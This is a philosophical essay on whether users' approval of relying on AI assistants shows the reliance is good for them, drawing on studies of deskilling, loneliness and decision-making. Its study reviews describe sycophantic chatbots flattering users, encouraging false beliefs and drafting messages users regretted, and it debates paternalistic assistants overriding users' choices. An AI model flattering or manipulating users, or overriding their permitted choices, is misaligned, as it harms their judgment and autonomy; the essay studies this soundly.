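Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, sympathises with Barnes but thinks that people's experience supports some of their claims better than others. A deaf woman knows whether she likes her life, but if she has never been able to hear, she is less well placed to know whether she would have been happier if she could. Marsh, an American philosopher, likewise feels sure that being a lawyer in Australia would have been less enjoyable, but admits to not really knowing. Someone who has lived both ways is better placed to compare them, and all three users have done so. But they now judge their memories of their earlier lives by whatever standards they have since acquired.

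Marsh also considers hermits who neither want nor can enjoy other people's company, and who insist that they are merely different. Many of us would not believe them, yet Marsh finds it hard to produce a compelling argument that their lives are worse. The bereaved man differs from these hermits because he used to enjoy his friends. If he became like them, his critics would have little evidence against his word except their intuitions about friendship.

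Marsh defends trusting contented people partly on the grounds that everyone adapts. If adaptation discredits what disabled people say about their wellbeing, it also casts doubt on what everyone else says about theirs. A critic of reliance on AI assistants who depends on satnav to get to the office and on other people to do their taxes has also adapted.

However, we cannot accept every contented report. *Disability, rationality, and justice* warns that doing so would leave some oppression unrecognised. We need evidence that does not depend on already thinking the lost thing was good. The bereaved man's approval would be less credible if he became distraught whenever the service was down, if he avoided any conversation about his friends, or if most people who had given up similar habits said they had not realised what they were missing. He could accept all of this as evidence without first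 agreeing that friendship is good for everyone.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* offers another way to avoid insulting people. It distinguishes preferences that are a bad guide to someone's interests from those that are only a bad guide to what they are entitled to. A widow who gives her food to her children may be right that this serves her interests, because she loves them or expects them to support her later. She is still entitled to as much healthcare as a widower who complains more. Similarly, the woman who relies on her assistant may be right that the arrangement suits her, but her contentment may be a poor reason for a developer to build an assistant that takes over millions of people's decisions by default.

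### Giving people more information

Defenders of endorsement can accept that adaptation is a problem and try to correct for it, most simply by telling people what their reliance has done. While he was still a desire theorist, Arneson hoped that people who had adapted to oppression would recover their wish for freedom or education if they considered their situation calmly and with full information. Informing people can work well when their adaptation rests on a false belief. If the bereaved man thinks his friends have forgotten him, but then learns that they ask after him every week, he may ring them.

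Information helps less when people have lost the ability to appreciate it. Arneson came to worry about victims of injustice so badly damaged that they would endorse their narrow desires even when fully informed and thinking clearly. This was one of his reasons for moving to an objective-list account. The programmer faces a much milder form of the same difficulty. An assistant could report exactly which skills have faded, but whether the programmer sees this as a serious loss depends partly on a feeling for good code, which may have faded too.

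Nussbaum has a more radical objection. SEWA, the organisation that lent money to Vasanti, made videos to show women the options open to them. Nussbaum argues that we think the videos improved the women's preferences only because we already value self-respect and economic independence. If the videos had taught women to hide indoors all day, or to believe they were made for physical abuse, we would not think their preferences had improved.

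This example is less decisive than it looks. A video teaching that women were made for physical abuse would misinform its viewers, and a defender of informed preferences could reject it for that reason alone. Nussbaum needs a case in which accurate information leads people to prefer something bad. Accurate information about how often friends let each other down might make the bereaved man keener on his assistant. But a defender of endorsement would deny that this was bad for him, and the example gives them no reason to change their mind.

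### Checking where the approval came from

Another correction is to ask how people came to approve. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman argued that whether a desire is a person's own depends on its history. He set three conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire's development, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to the process. Second, their lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, their reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. If an assistant flattered a user into approving of it, and the user would have resisted on noticing the flattery, the approval would not count.

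Nobody manipulated the three users, so all three cases would pass a test that only rules out manipulation. Christman's conditions are more demanding, because something can inhibit self-reflection without anyone intending it. If the woman has become worse at examining her life because she leaves her decisions to an assistant, her approval may fail the second condition even though the assistant was always honest with her.

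In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) apply a historical view that draws on Christman to people who make decisions with AI. They focus on domain-specific autonomy, a person's capacity to govern their own actions within one area of skill or expertise. A doctor might lose it in diagnosis but keep it everywhere else. It requires both competence (the ability to make informed judgments in that area) and authenticity (the values the person applies there are really their own).

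They think AI threatens competence partly because it gives few signs of failure. A broken shovel looks or feels wrong, but a wrong answer from an AI often looks like a right one. Users then don't feel the doubt that would normally make them think harder. Over time they may also lose confidence in their unaided judgment. This would give the adaptive-preference argument a plausible mechanism, since people who trust themselves less have more reason to approve of leaving things to an assistant.

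Buijsman and colleagues argue that authenticity requires at least that people can become aware of changes in their values, because otherwise they cannot judge whether those changes fit who they are. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with the help of a biased AI and shifted towards its opinion. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and only 30% when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues expect such shifts to accumulate over years of use, which is a reasonable worry but goes well beyond the evidence from an experiment on one topic.

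This possibility makes the woman's approval harder to interpret. She knows she leaves decisions to the assistant, and she endorses that. If the assistant has also gradually made her care more about salary and less about interesting work, she has not endorsed that change, because she does not know about it. But her approval of the assistant's choices may depend on that change.

Buijsman and colleagues do not think every loss of autonomy matters. A coder who loses some unaided ability may be no worse off if they can produce better code with AI than they could before. They are much more worried about people losing control of their decisions and values. As a remedy, they propose "positive friction", meaning small interruptions that prompt people to reflect, and systems that adapt to each user's values. They admit that positive friction needs more testing. Adaptive systems could backfire if the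 user's values have already shifted, because they would help to preserve the shifted values.

A historical test also risks being too strict. Most of us never noticed how we came to value what we do, so a test that required us to notice would rule out most of our values. Buijsman and colleagues avoid this by requiring only that people could in principle become aware of the change. But once someone points out the change to the woman, she has to decide whether it fits who she is, and she will probably use her current values to decide.

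### Asking the person as they were before

The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience suggests that the woman's judgment before she relied on an assistant has no special authority either, even though reliance had not yet affected it. Transformative experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about.

Paul (2014), in *Becoming a Vampire*, imagines that all your friends have become vampires. They love it and urge you to join them, but they say no human can understand what it is like. You cannot find out by imagining it, and your friends' enthusiasm is suspect because they now have the preferences of vampires. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. Suppose a happily childless woman learns that almost everyone who becomes a parent ends up preferring it. She must either betray the person she is now by acting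 on this evidence or risk missing what would have mattered most to her.

The woman with the assistant faces the same problem in reverse. Before she had it, she had never had a good adviser available at every hour, and she may have romanticized making her own decisions. Now she has lived both with and without such an adviser, but the assistant may have helped form the preferences she uses to compare the two. Asking which desires she wants to have would not settle the matter, because these higher-order preferences can change too, as *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (2021) points out.

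Using an assistant is not much like becoming a vampire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry, some of Paul's critics argue that people can learn a good deal about parenthood from babysitting. Similarly, anyone who has had a domineering friend knows something about letting others decide. The entry's description of love is a closer comparison. Having coffee or dinner with someone does not transform you, but after several decades you may have changed in ways you could not have imagined. The woman probably began by asking about a washing machine. There may have been no moment when she chose the arrangement she now has, so it is unclear which of her earlier selves we should ask.

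Both selves may even be right. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that an adaptive preference can be good for the person who now has it, even if a different change would have been better for their earlier self. If so, the evenings with the assistant may be best for the bereaved man as he is now, even if his earlier self would have done better to keep his friends. That would be a reason to discourage the habit at the start, but not to take it away from him now.

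A cautious developer might require that a person approve of relying on an assistant both before and after they start. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains why this can still go wrong, using the example of a person deciding whether to adopt a child. The numbers in that example can also be applied to reliance. Suppose that before relying on an assistant, someone values a life with it at 128 and a life without it at 120, and will keep these values if they never start. If they start, they will come to value the life with the assistant at 12 and the life without it at 8. They prefer reliance both before and after, but they end up valuing their life at 12, when they would have valued it at 120 if they had never started. This could describe someone whose days have become flat and who cannot imagine coping without the assistant.

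Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of how a person's different selves value each life. If the present self counts three times as much as the future one, the life with the assistant scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. The life without it scores 120, so the person should not start using it.

But this method is vulnerable to adaptation in the opposite case. In Pettigrew's other example, the person is slightly against the change at first, valuing it at 8 and the alternative at 12, but afterwards values it at 128. If the future self has weight *w*, the change scores 8(1 − *w*) + 128*w* = 8 + 120*w*, which is more than 12 whenever *w* is greater than one thirtieth. That may be the right answer for a loving parent. For an assistant, it means that if reliance makes people enthusiastic enough, their later values will decide the result even when given very little weight. Pettigrew allows people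 to give less weight to selves they do not recognise, but also notes that many of us have never settled on any weights.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that when an experience transforms people, their own judgments may not identify a single best option, because they might be happy either way. They suggest that a welfare standard might settle such cases, though it may have to compare goods that have no common measure.

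### How many goods endorsement needs

All three corrections seem to rely on goods that commonly appear on objective lists, namely knowledge, autonomy and practical reason. We inform people because true beliefs are better than false ones, we check how they came to approve of their reliance because they should form their own values, and we consult their earlier selves because those selves could still reason well.

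Even "thinking clearly" is not a neutral standard. Pettigrew considers someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and asks whether they would agree on reflection to pay £200. The answer may depend on whether it is irrational to care much less about one's distant future, and theorists disagree about that. A developer would need to take a position on this to decide whether a clear-thinking programmer would give up free evenings now for a skill that might be useful in twenty years.

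A defender of endorsement can say that approval counts only when it rests on true beliefs and practical reason, without holding that these are good for people in themselves. Similarly, a judge must be sober for a verdict to be reliable, but it does not follow that sobriety is one of the things that make the judge's life go well. These requirements therefore do not by themselves make endorsement a list theory.

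This defence is weaker when reliance lasts for years. The judge has to be sober only on the day, but the woman has to remain able to judge for as long as a developer uses her approval as a test. The developer then has grounds to protect her practical reason even if she is indifferent to it, so in practice it would count much like a good on an objective list.

Suppose she considers all this while her judgment is intact and decides to give it up. Those who think her approval makes things good for her must accept the decision, even though nobody will learn much from her approval afterwards. Many people would object, as nearly all capability theorists object to voluntary slavery. They might think practical reason is good for her whatever she decides, or only that her present self should not be able to silence all her later ones. The second explanation is enough to justify protecting her judgment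 and does not require an objective theory of wellbeing.

So an endorsement test needs a short list of conditions. People must be able to reflect on their lives, have reasonably accurate beliefs about how their reliance affects them, and be free of influences that bypass their judgment. These conditions don't show that friendship, achievement or play is good for anyone, and someone without friends, such as a hermit, may reflect better than most people.

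One could try to lengthen the list by arguing that other goods support reflection. Friends point out our mistakes, for example, and the bereaved man might judge his situation better if he still saw his. But this argument makes friendship only a means to better judgment, and a frank sister or a good therapist might do as well. It supports even less for the programmer, who needs to understand only enough about code to know roughly what they have given up. Anyone who thinks that these two users have lost something good in itself will have to defend a longer list on other grounds.

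One advantage of the short list over a longer one is that it largely avoids Barnes's objection. A critic who dismisses the bereaved man's contentment because he has no friends is assuming that friendship is good for him, which he may deny. It is harder for the woman to deny that her judgment matters while asking others to respect her considered approval.

She could reply that she needs only enough judgment to review one arrangement from time to time, and that seems right. Patients leave most medical decisions to a good doctor and can still tell when the doctor has stopped listening to them. But she would probably have to keep making some important decisions herself, because someone who has not chosen a job in ten years has little to compare the assistant's choices with.

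## What studies find about losses that users approve of or do not notice

ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so no study has followed anyone like the woman through ten years of leaving decisions to an assistant. Researchers have run experiments lasting ten minutes to about a month, and analysed medical records and large samples of conversations.

Evidence that reliance causes losses does not by itself count against endorsement tests, because users may object to those losses too. We also need to know whether reliance reduced something on the usual lists of goods, whether users noticed or approved, and whether accurate information would have changed their minds. If a student approves of a chatbot only because she wrongly thinks she is learning from it, an idealised endorsement test can detect the problem. If she would still approve after learning the truth, only a test based on a list of goods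 would identify a loss. Researchers usually measure the loss and sometimes the approval, but they rarely tell users about the loss and ask again whether they approve. We therefore mostly have to infer how this information would have affected their approval.

### Competence in programmers, students and doctors

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that would write the complete answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people working without AI had run into and fixed more errors.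 The quiz tested the understanding needed to check an assistant's work rather than the ability to write code, so the result should worry programmers who give up writing code but plan to keep checking the assistant's.

The assisted programmers partly noticed the loss. They reported learning less than the others did, though both groups said they had enjoyed the work. They would have needed more information to know how large the loss was, but they already knew there was one. Whether they would have minded depends on whether they wanted to know Trio, and people taking part for a flat $150 may not have cared. In two earlier pilots, a quarter to a third of the people Shen and Tamkin had asked to work without AI used it anyway.

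The programmers used the assistant in different ways, with very different results:

| What they asked the assistant to do | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Answer a few questions, then write all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
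| Write code and explain it | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better scores may come from better programmers. But if the figures are even roughly right, the people who had the assistant write everything finished less than five minutes sooner than those who also asked it questions. Someone who would happily give up a skill to save a day's work might not do so to save five minutes. An informed version of the programmer would know how little time the questions add, and might well disapprove of how the programmer uses the assistant now, without caring any more about the craft of coding.

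Like most of the evidence about coding, Shen and Tamkin's experiment measured a failure to learn, whereas the programmer is forgetting something already learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a field study of how people build elite skills, found a change in practice style that is consistent with AI use. It traces the change to differences between cohorts, not to established users taking up AI, and does not establish that AI caused it. The participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from newer coding agents, which need fewer questions from the user.

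Students can badly misjudge how much they are learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two GPT-4 chatbots on nearly a thousand students. According to PsyPost, the students were in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 and had four ninety-minute maths sessions. One chatbot resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and the other was instructed to protect learning. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an early version of the paper, reports that students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group while they had it, but 17% worse once they lost it. The protective version improved practice results by 127% and prevented at least some of the later harm.

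A student whose practice marks have risen by half has good reason to think the chatbot is helping, even if they are learning little, so their present approval is a poor guide. Idealised endorsement is a better one, because most students practising maths presumably want to be able to do it afterwards. Anthropic's exception for people who want to improve their own abilities would probably cover these students.

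Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar but smaller effect in adults after about ten minutes. Their participants worked through fraction problems. Some had help from GPT-5, which the researchers removed without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these three problems and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the main part of the experiment, and AI could have kept people with weak arithmetic from being excluded. A second experiment with 585 people corrected this, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but this difference was no longer statistically significant. So the evidence that AI makes people give up sooner is weaker than the evidence that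 it makes them less accurate.

Liu and colleagues had given the assistant the correct solutions in advance, so wrong answers from the AI cannot explain the drop. Participants who said they mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants had little at stake, because they earned the same whether they were right or wrong. Most would probably not care if told they had become slightly rusty at fractions, and it is hard to say they would be wrong not to.

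The best evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI system that detects polyps. The study covered more than 1,400 procedures, all performed without AI. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports that the proportion in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

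The doctors had little chance of noticing this, since a colon with a missed adenoma looks healthy to the doctor at the time. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise. The doctors would presumably have wanted to know. Some might then have practised regularly without the system, while others might have insisted on always having it. As with the translator, which response is better depends on how secure their access to it is.

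The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the centres between the two periods. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The study also tested an image-recognition system, not an assistant that people talk to. Most of the harm from a missed adenoma falls on the patient, so the doctors' strong reason to care about the skill does not show that the skill is good for them.

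### Comfort, loneliness and time with other people

The bereaved man finds his evening conversations comforting, and several experiments suggest that he is right about their immediate effect. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session than before it, and on four of the seven days they felt less lonely than a control group. They had underestimated how much the chatbot would help, which shows that users can overlook benefits as well as losses. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that a wellbeing app improved students' positive feelings but did not reduce their negative ones.

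A conversation with an AI companion may bring immediate relief without making someone's life less lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

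*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. By the end, participants on average felt slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Critics of endorsement tests fear this combination because someone who feels less lonely has little reason to notice that they are seeing their friends less. But the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the change of season could explain both results.

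People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, saw others less and were more emotionally dependent on it. Fang and colleagues did not randomise the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked more. The effects of topic, which they did randomise, were small and mixed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot. Average use was about five minutes a day, far less than the bereaved man's. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that participants received $100 for finishing the trial, so finishing it does not show that they approved of it.

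In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much an AI acted as if it wanted to befriend people. They altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of their own. A representative sample of 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

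At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had fallen to 4 points. Over the same period, they became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the warm versions, and felt less understood. The warm versions had no detectable effect on their emotional health or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who discussed British politics.

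Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking the AI from wanting it, and found that 23% of participants came to want it more but like it less over the month. They call this a sign of dependency forming. That description is stronger than the evidence supports, because they classified people by changes in their own ratings, and some ratings would move that way by chance. But the pattern was more common with the warm versions of the AI, which produced about one extra case for every 23 people.

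It is unclear whether these participants approved of their AI. They resemble Parfit's addict, who craves a drug that gives no pleasure. Many would probably reconsider if they saw a chart of their enjoyment falling as their attachment grew, so idealised endorsement could detect the problem. A list of goods would add little, because Kirk and colleagues found no damage to participants' relationships. The main loss may have been time they could have spent on something better.

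Information might help less if an assistant changed what people expect of their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, with 3,075 participants in total, of AI that readily tells users they are right. Some participants used such an AI for three weeks. They became almost as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives.

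When the researchers offered a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better. Telling them that its advice was poor might change few minds. They might respond more to hearing that it could make them less satisfied with their friendships. But some would presumably reply that they had learned what it was like to have someone listen properly, and that their friends had never been very good at it. A test of idealised endorsement would have to accept that reply if it survived reflection, whereas a list theorist could still count the lost satisfaction in friendship as a harm. This experiment comes closer than any other to producing the bereaved man's situation, but it lasted only three weeks, and lower satisfaction does not show that anyone lost a friend.

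### Flattering advice and decisions handed to an assistant

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with an AI. Half talked to a sycophantic version and half to one that disagreed more readily. On seven-point scales, people who used the sycophantic version felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more, rated its answers 9% higher and were keener to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science*, with 2,405 participants in three experiments, and again found that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility.

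Practical reason includes reflecting critically on one's own conduct, and these participants did less of that while approving of the AI more. The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. People whose AI did bring up the other side were more willing to make amends, so better information of this kind can affect how people judge a quarrel. But they rated that AI lower. A user could accept that a blunter assistant would improve their judgment and still prefer the flattering one, and it is unclear which of these attitudes an endorsement test should count.

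Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do about the quarrel, not what they did. Outside readers had judged the quarrels in an earlier experiment, but nobody judged the participants' own quarrels, so some participants who believed they were in the right may have been correct.

People reject some of the advice that AI gives them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, reviews earlier research on advice. In one experiment, people reported following an AI's suggestions about health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes, but in another, few people adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. The woman who leaves her decisions to an assistant may also notice when its reasons are weak.

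In the largest study of people like her, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that conversations with Claude could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential. The most common severe form, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software, so by this measure the woman is at greater risk than the programmer.

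Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. These users may not have seen the risk, or, as Sharma and colleagues allow, many people may like to defer. Because developers use ratings in training, the researchers also used 360 invented prompts to test a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Picking the answers that this model scored highest neither increased nor reduced disempowering answers by much.

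In a much smaller number of conversations, there was evidence that users had actually been harmed. What they thought about it afterwards depended on the kind of harm:

- Some users came to believe things such as conspiracy theories with the assistant's encouragement. This happened in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended, and conversations of this kind received better ratings than average.
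- Some users took actions that went against their own values, such as sending messages that the assistant had written. This happened in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. Many regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", and conversations of this kind received much worse ratings than average.
- The researchers found nobody in the 1.5 million conversations who had clearly adopted value judgments that were not their own.

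Present approval clearly fails as a test for the false beliefs, but idealised endorsement handles them easily. The regretted messages would fail a test of retrospective endorsement. They also show what could go wrong for the woman whose assistant writes her replies to her partner, but not that most people who send such messages come to regret them. Sharma and colleagues used regret as one of the signs that a user had acted against their values, so the low ratings partly reflect how they identified these cases. A user who was pleased with every such message they sent would not have been among the 270.

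The study found no cases of borrowed values, but this is the least reassuring of these results. The researchers could identify such a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. A woman who had gradually come to share her assistant's view of a good career would have no reason to mention it, and no single conversation would reveal the change. This is also the kind of harm that idealised endorsement is most likely to miss. The study gives no evidence that users often adopt values in this way, but its method was very unlikely to find any.

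### Two weeks without AI

Few of these studies gave people a chance to compare life with an assistant to life without one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants and installed software that blocked the assistants in the browser. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for two weeks and 319 to stop for one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. They did not spend less time working. Their mood and general psychological wellbeing did not change significantly.

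About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company. When they lost access, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Relying on an assistant for tasks may therefore reduce people's contact with others as well as their skills. The programmer has accepted the loss of a skill, but may never have considered that asking an assistant about a bug means not asking a colleague.

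Many participants noticed a difference only after they had stopped. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a decline or a mixture. Two weeks after the experiment, this group was still less lonely than the other. It also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each, but these two differences had not been significant when the experiment ended, so they are less certain than the result for loneliness.

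The experience may have changed some people's minds about how much they wanted to use AI. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using it considerably less than the one-day group did, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. People may have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Or they may have sincerely wanted to cut down and not managed it, in which case they were still relying on something they no longer fully endorsed, and a developer who judged endorsement from usage would have missed this.

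The experiment has other weaknesses. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and about a fifth of those who completed the two weeks had used AI during that time. A report after two weeks without AI also differs from reflective endorsement. The participants learned what those two weeks were like, but that is too little time to rebuild a neglected friendship or learn a trade.

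Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. This was a sensible design, but it excluded the users most attached to their assistants. The woman might have asked her assistant whether to accept the money, and the bereaved man would probably have refused it.

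## Whether an assistant with a list of goods would be paternalistic

Suppose a developer, worried by studies like these, trains its assistant to protect a list of goods that includes competence, friendship and practical reason. The assistant would treat the bereaved man's lapsed friendships as a loss even though he does not. Many people would criticize this as paternalistic. Whether they would be right depends on what paternalism is and on what the assistant does about the loss.

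### Definitions of paternalism

Gerald Dworkin (a different philosopher from Ronald Dworkin, who defended the endorsement constraint) gives three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z if:

- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
- X acts without Y's consent.
- X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's wellbeing, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

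He finds the first condition the hardest to define. For example, a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that the father interfered with anyone's liberty. An assistant that refuses to write code raises the same difficulty, because the programmer may have no claim to its help.

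Seana Shiffrin's account avoids this difficulty by looking at the paternalist's motives. On her definition, which Fox (2019) quotes in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, A behaves paternalistically towards B if A's behaviour:

- aims to affect B or B's sphere of legitimate agency;
- substitutes A's judgment or agency for B's;
- concerns B's own interests, or other matters legitimately under B's control;
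- rests on A's view that A's judgment or agency is in some respect better than B's, or as likely to be.

Under Shiffrin's definition, A does not have to be acting for B's good. In one of her examples, a member of an audience is bungling an important question, and a colleague cuts in to ask it properly. Jonathan Quong thinks this definition covers too much. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), he requires that A be trying to improve B's wellbeing, interests or values in some situation B faces, and that A be acting on a negative judgment of B's ability to handle the situation well, assuming that B has the relevant information.

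Fox gives a case that favours looking at motives. Angus is trying to give up smoking, and his brother Malcolm gets up early to buy every packet of Angus's favourite brand in the local shops. Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights and may be helping him to do what he most wants, but he still treats Angus like a child. However, Fox thinks Shiffrin and Quong have left out an important point, that a true paternalist must care about the person as well as believe them incompetent, because the belief alone does not move anyone to act. That care makes the act less insulting and partly excuses the paternalist who turns out to be wrong.

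If Fox is right, an assistant may lack an excuse that the bereaved man's worried sister would have. She can say that she pestered him because she loves him. The assistant may not care about anyone, and the people who trained it may be kind but have never heard of him.

Volberg (2015) objects in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing* that Quong's account makes impossible demands on us if paternalism is a prima facie wrong we have a duty to reduce. The worry is understandable, since friends often correctly think that one of them is about to do something silly.

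Philosophers also distinguish soft from hard paternalism. In an example from Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and we cannot warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft view. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought a choice less than fully voluntary if the person is under duress, is mistaken about a relevant fact, reasons badly, or is too upset to think clearly. The worse and less reversible the possible harm, the more voluntary a choice has to be before others must leave it alone.

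By this standard, a soft paternalist could intervene with the bereaved man, because grief may be clouding his judgment. The programmer is risking a skill that practice would probably restore, so a moderately voluntary choice is enough to rule out intervention. The woman who lets an assistant run her life has thought about it and knows what she is doing. Overruling her would probably require hard paternalism, unless years of reliance have damaged her judgment.

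A paternalist can correct a person's means or their ends. If people prefer safety to convenience, making them wear seat belts corrects only their means. Making a motorcyclist wear a helmet corrects an end, if the motorcyclist cares more about the wind in their hair than about safety. A student who wants to learn maths but keeps asking a chatbot for the answers has chosen a bad means. The programmer does not want to keep the skill, so an assistant that tried to preserve it would be correcting an end. People who object to lists of goods are usually worried about the correction of ends.

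### From holding a list to interfering

The objection to an assistant with a list can be set out as follows:

1. The assistant works from a list of things that are good for users whatever the users think.
2. So it will sometimes classify a user's reliance as bad for that user when the user disagrees.
3. It will then act on its own classification instead of the user's view.
4. Acting in this way interferes with users, or replaces their judgment, for their own good and without their consent.
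5. So the assistant will be paternalistic.

The second step is true of any list that some users reject. It does not make the assistant paternalistic even on Quong's account, because one can think that a man is wrong about friendship without thinking that he cannot run his life, and because Quong's definition applies only to acts.

The third step does not follow from the first two, as Mill's views show. In *On Liberty*, Mill held that some ways of living are better than others and that individuality is part of wellbeing. He still opposed compelling people for their own good, for at least three reasons. Ordinary people know far more about their own circumstances than outsiders, who have to rely on general presumptions that may not fit the case. People also develop judgment only by making choices. And a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if another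 would be better in itself.

The first reason is weaker when an assistant has read a user's messages for five years, though its information is limited to what the user has typed. Mill's second reason counts against forcing a better arrangement on the woman, but it also suggests that her present arrangement is bad for her, since the assistant is making the choices that would have exercised her judgment.

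Arneson goes further than Mill and accepts that an objective list can justify hard paternalism. He argues that no right against interference is absolute, because any such right covers trivial cases as well as serious ones. A right to property covers a spare shirt button, and a right against paternalism covers seat-belt laws as well as a theocracy that dictates nearly every choice. If an interference is very slight and the good at stake is enormous, Arneson thinks refusing to interfere is "fanaticism".

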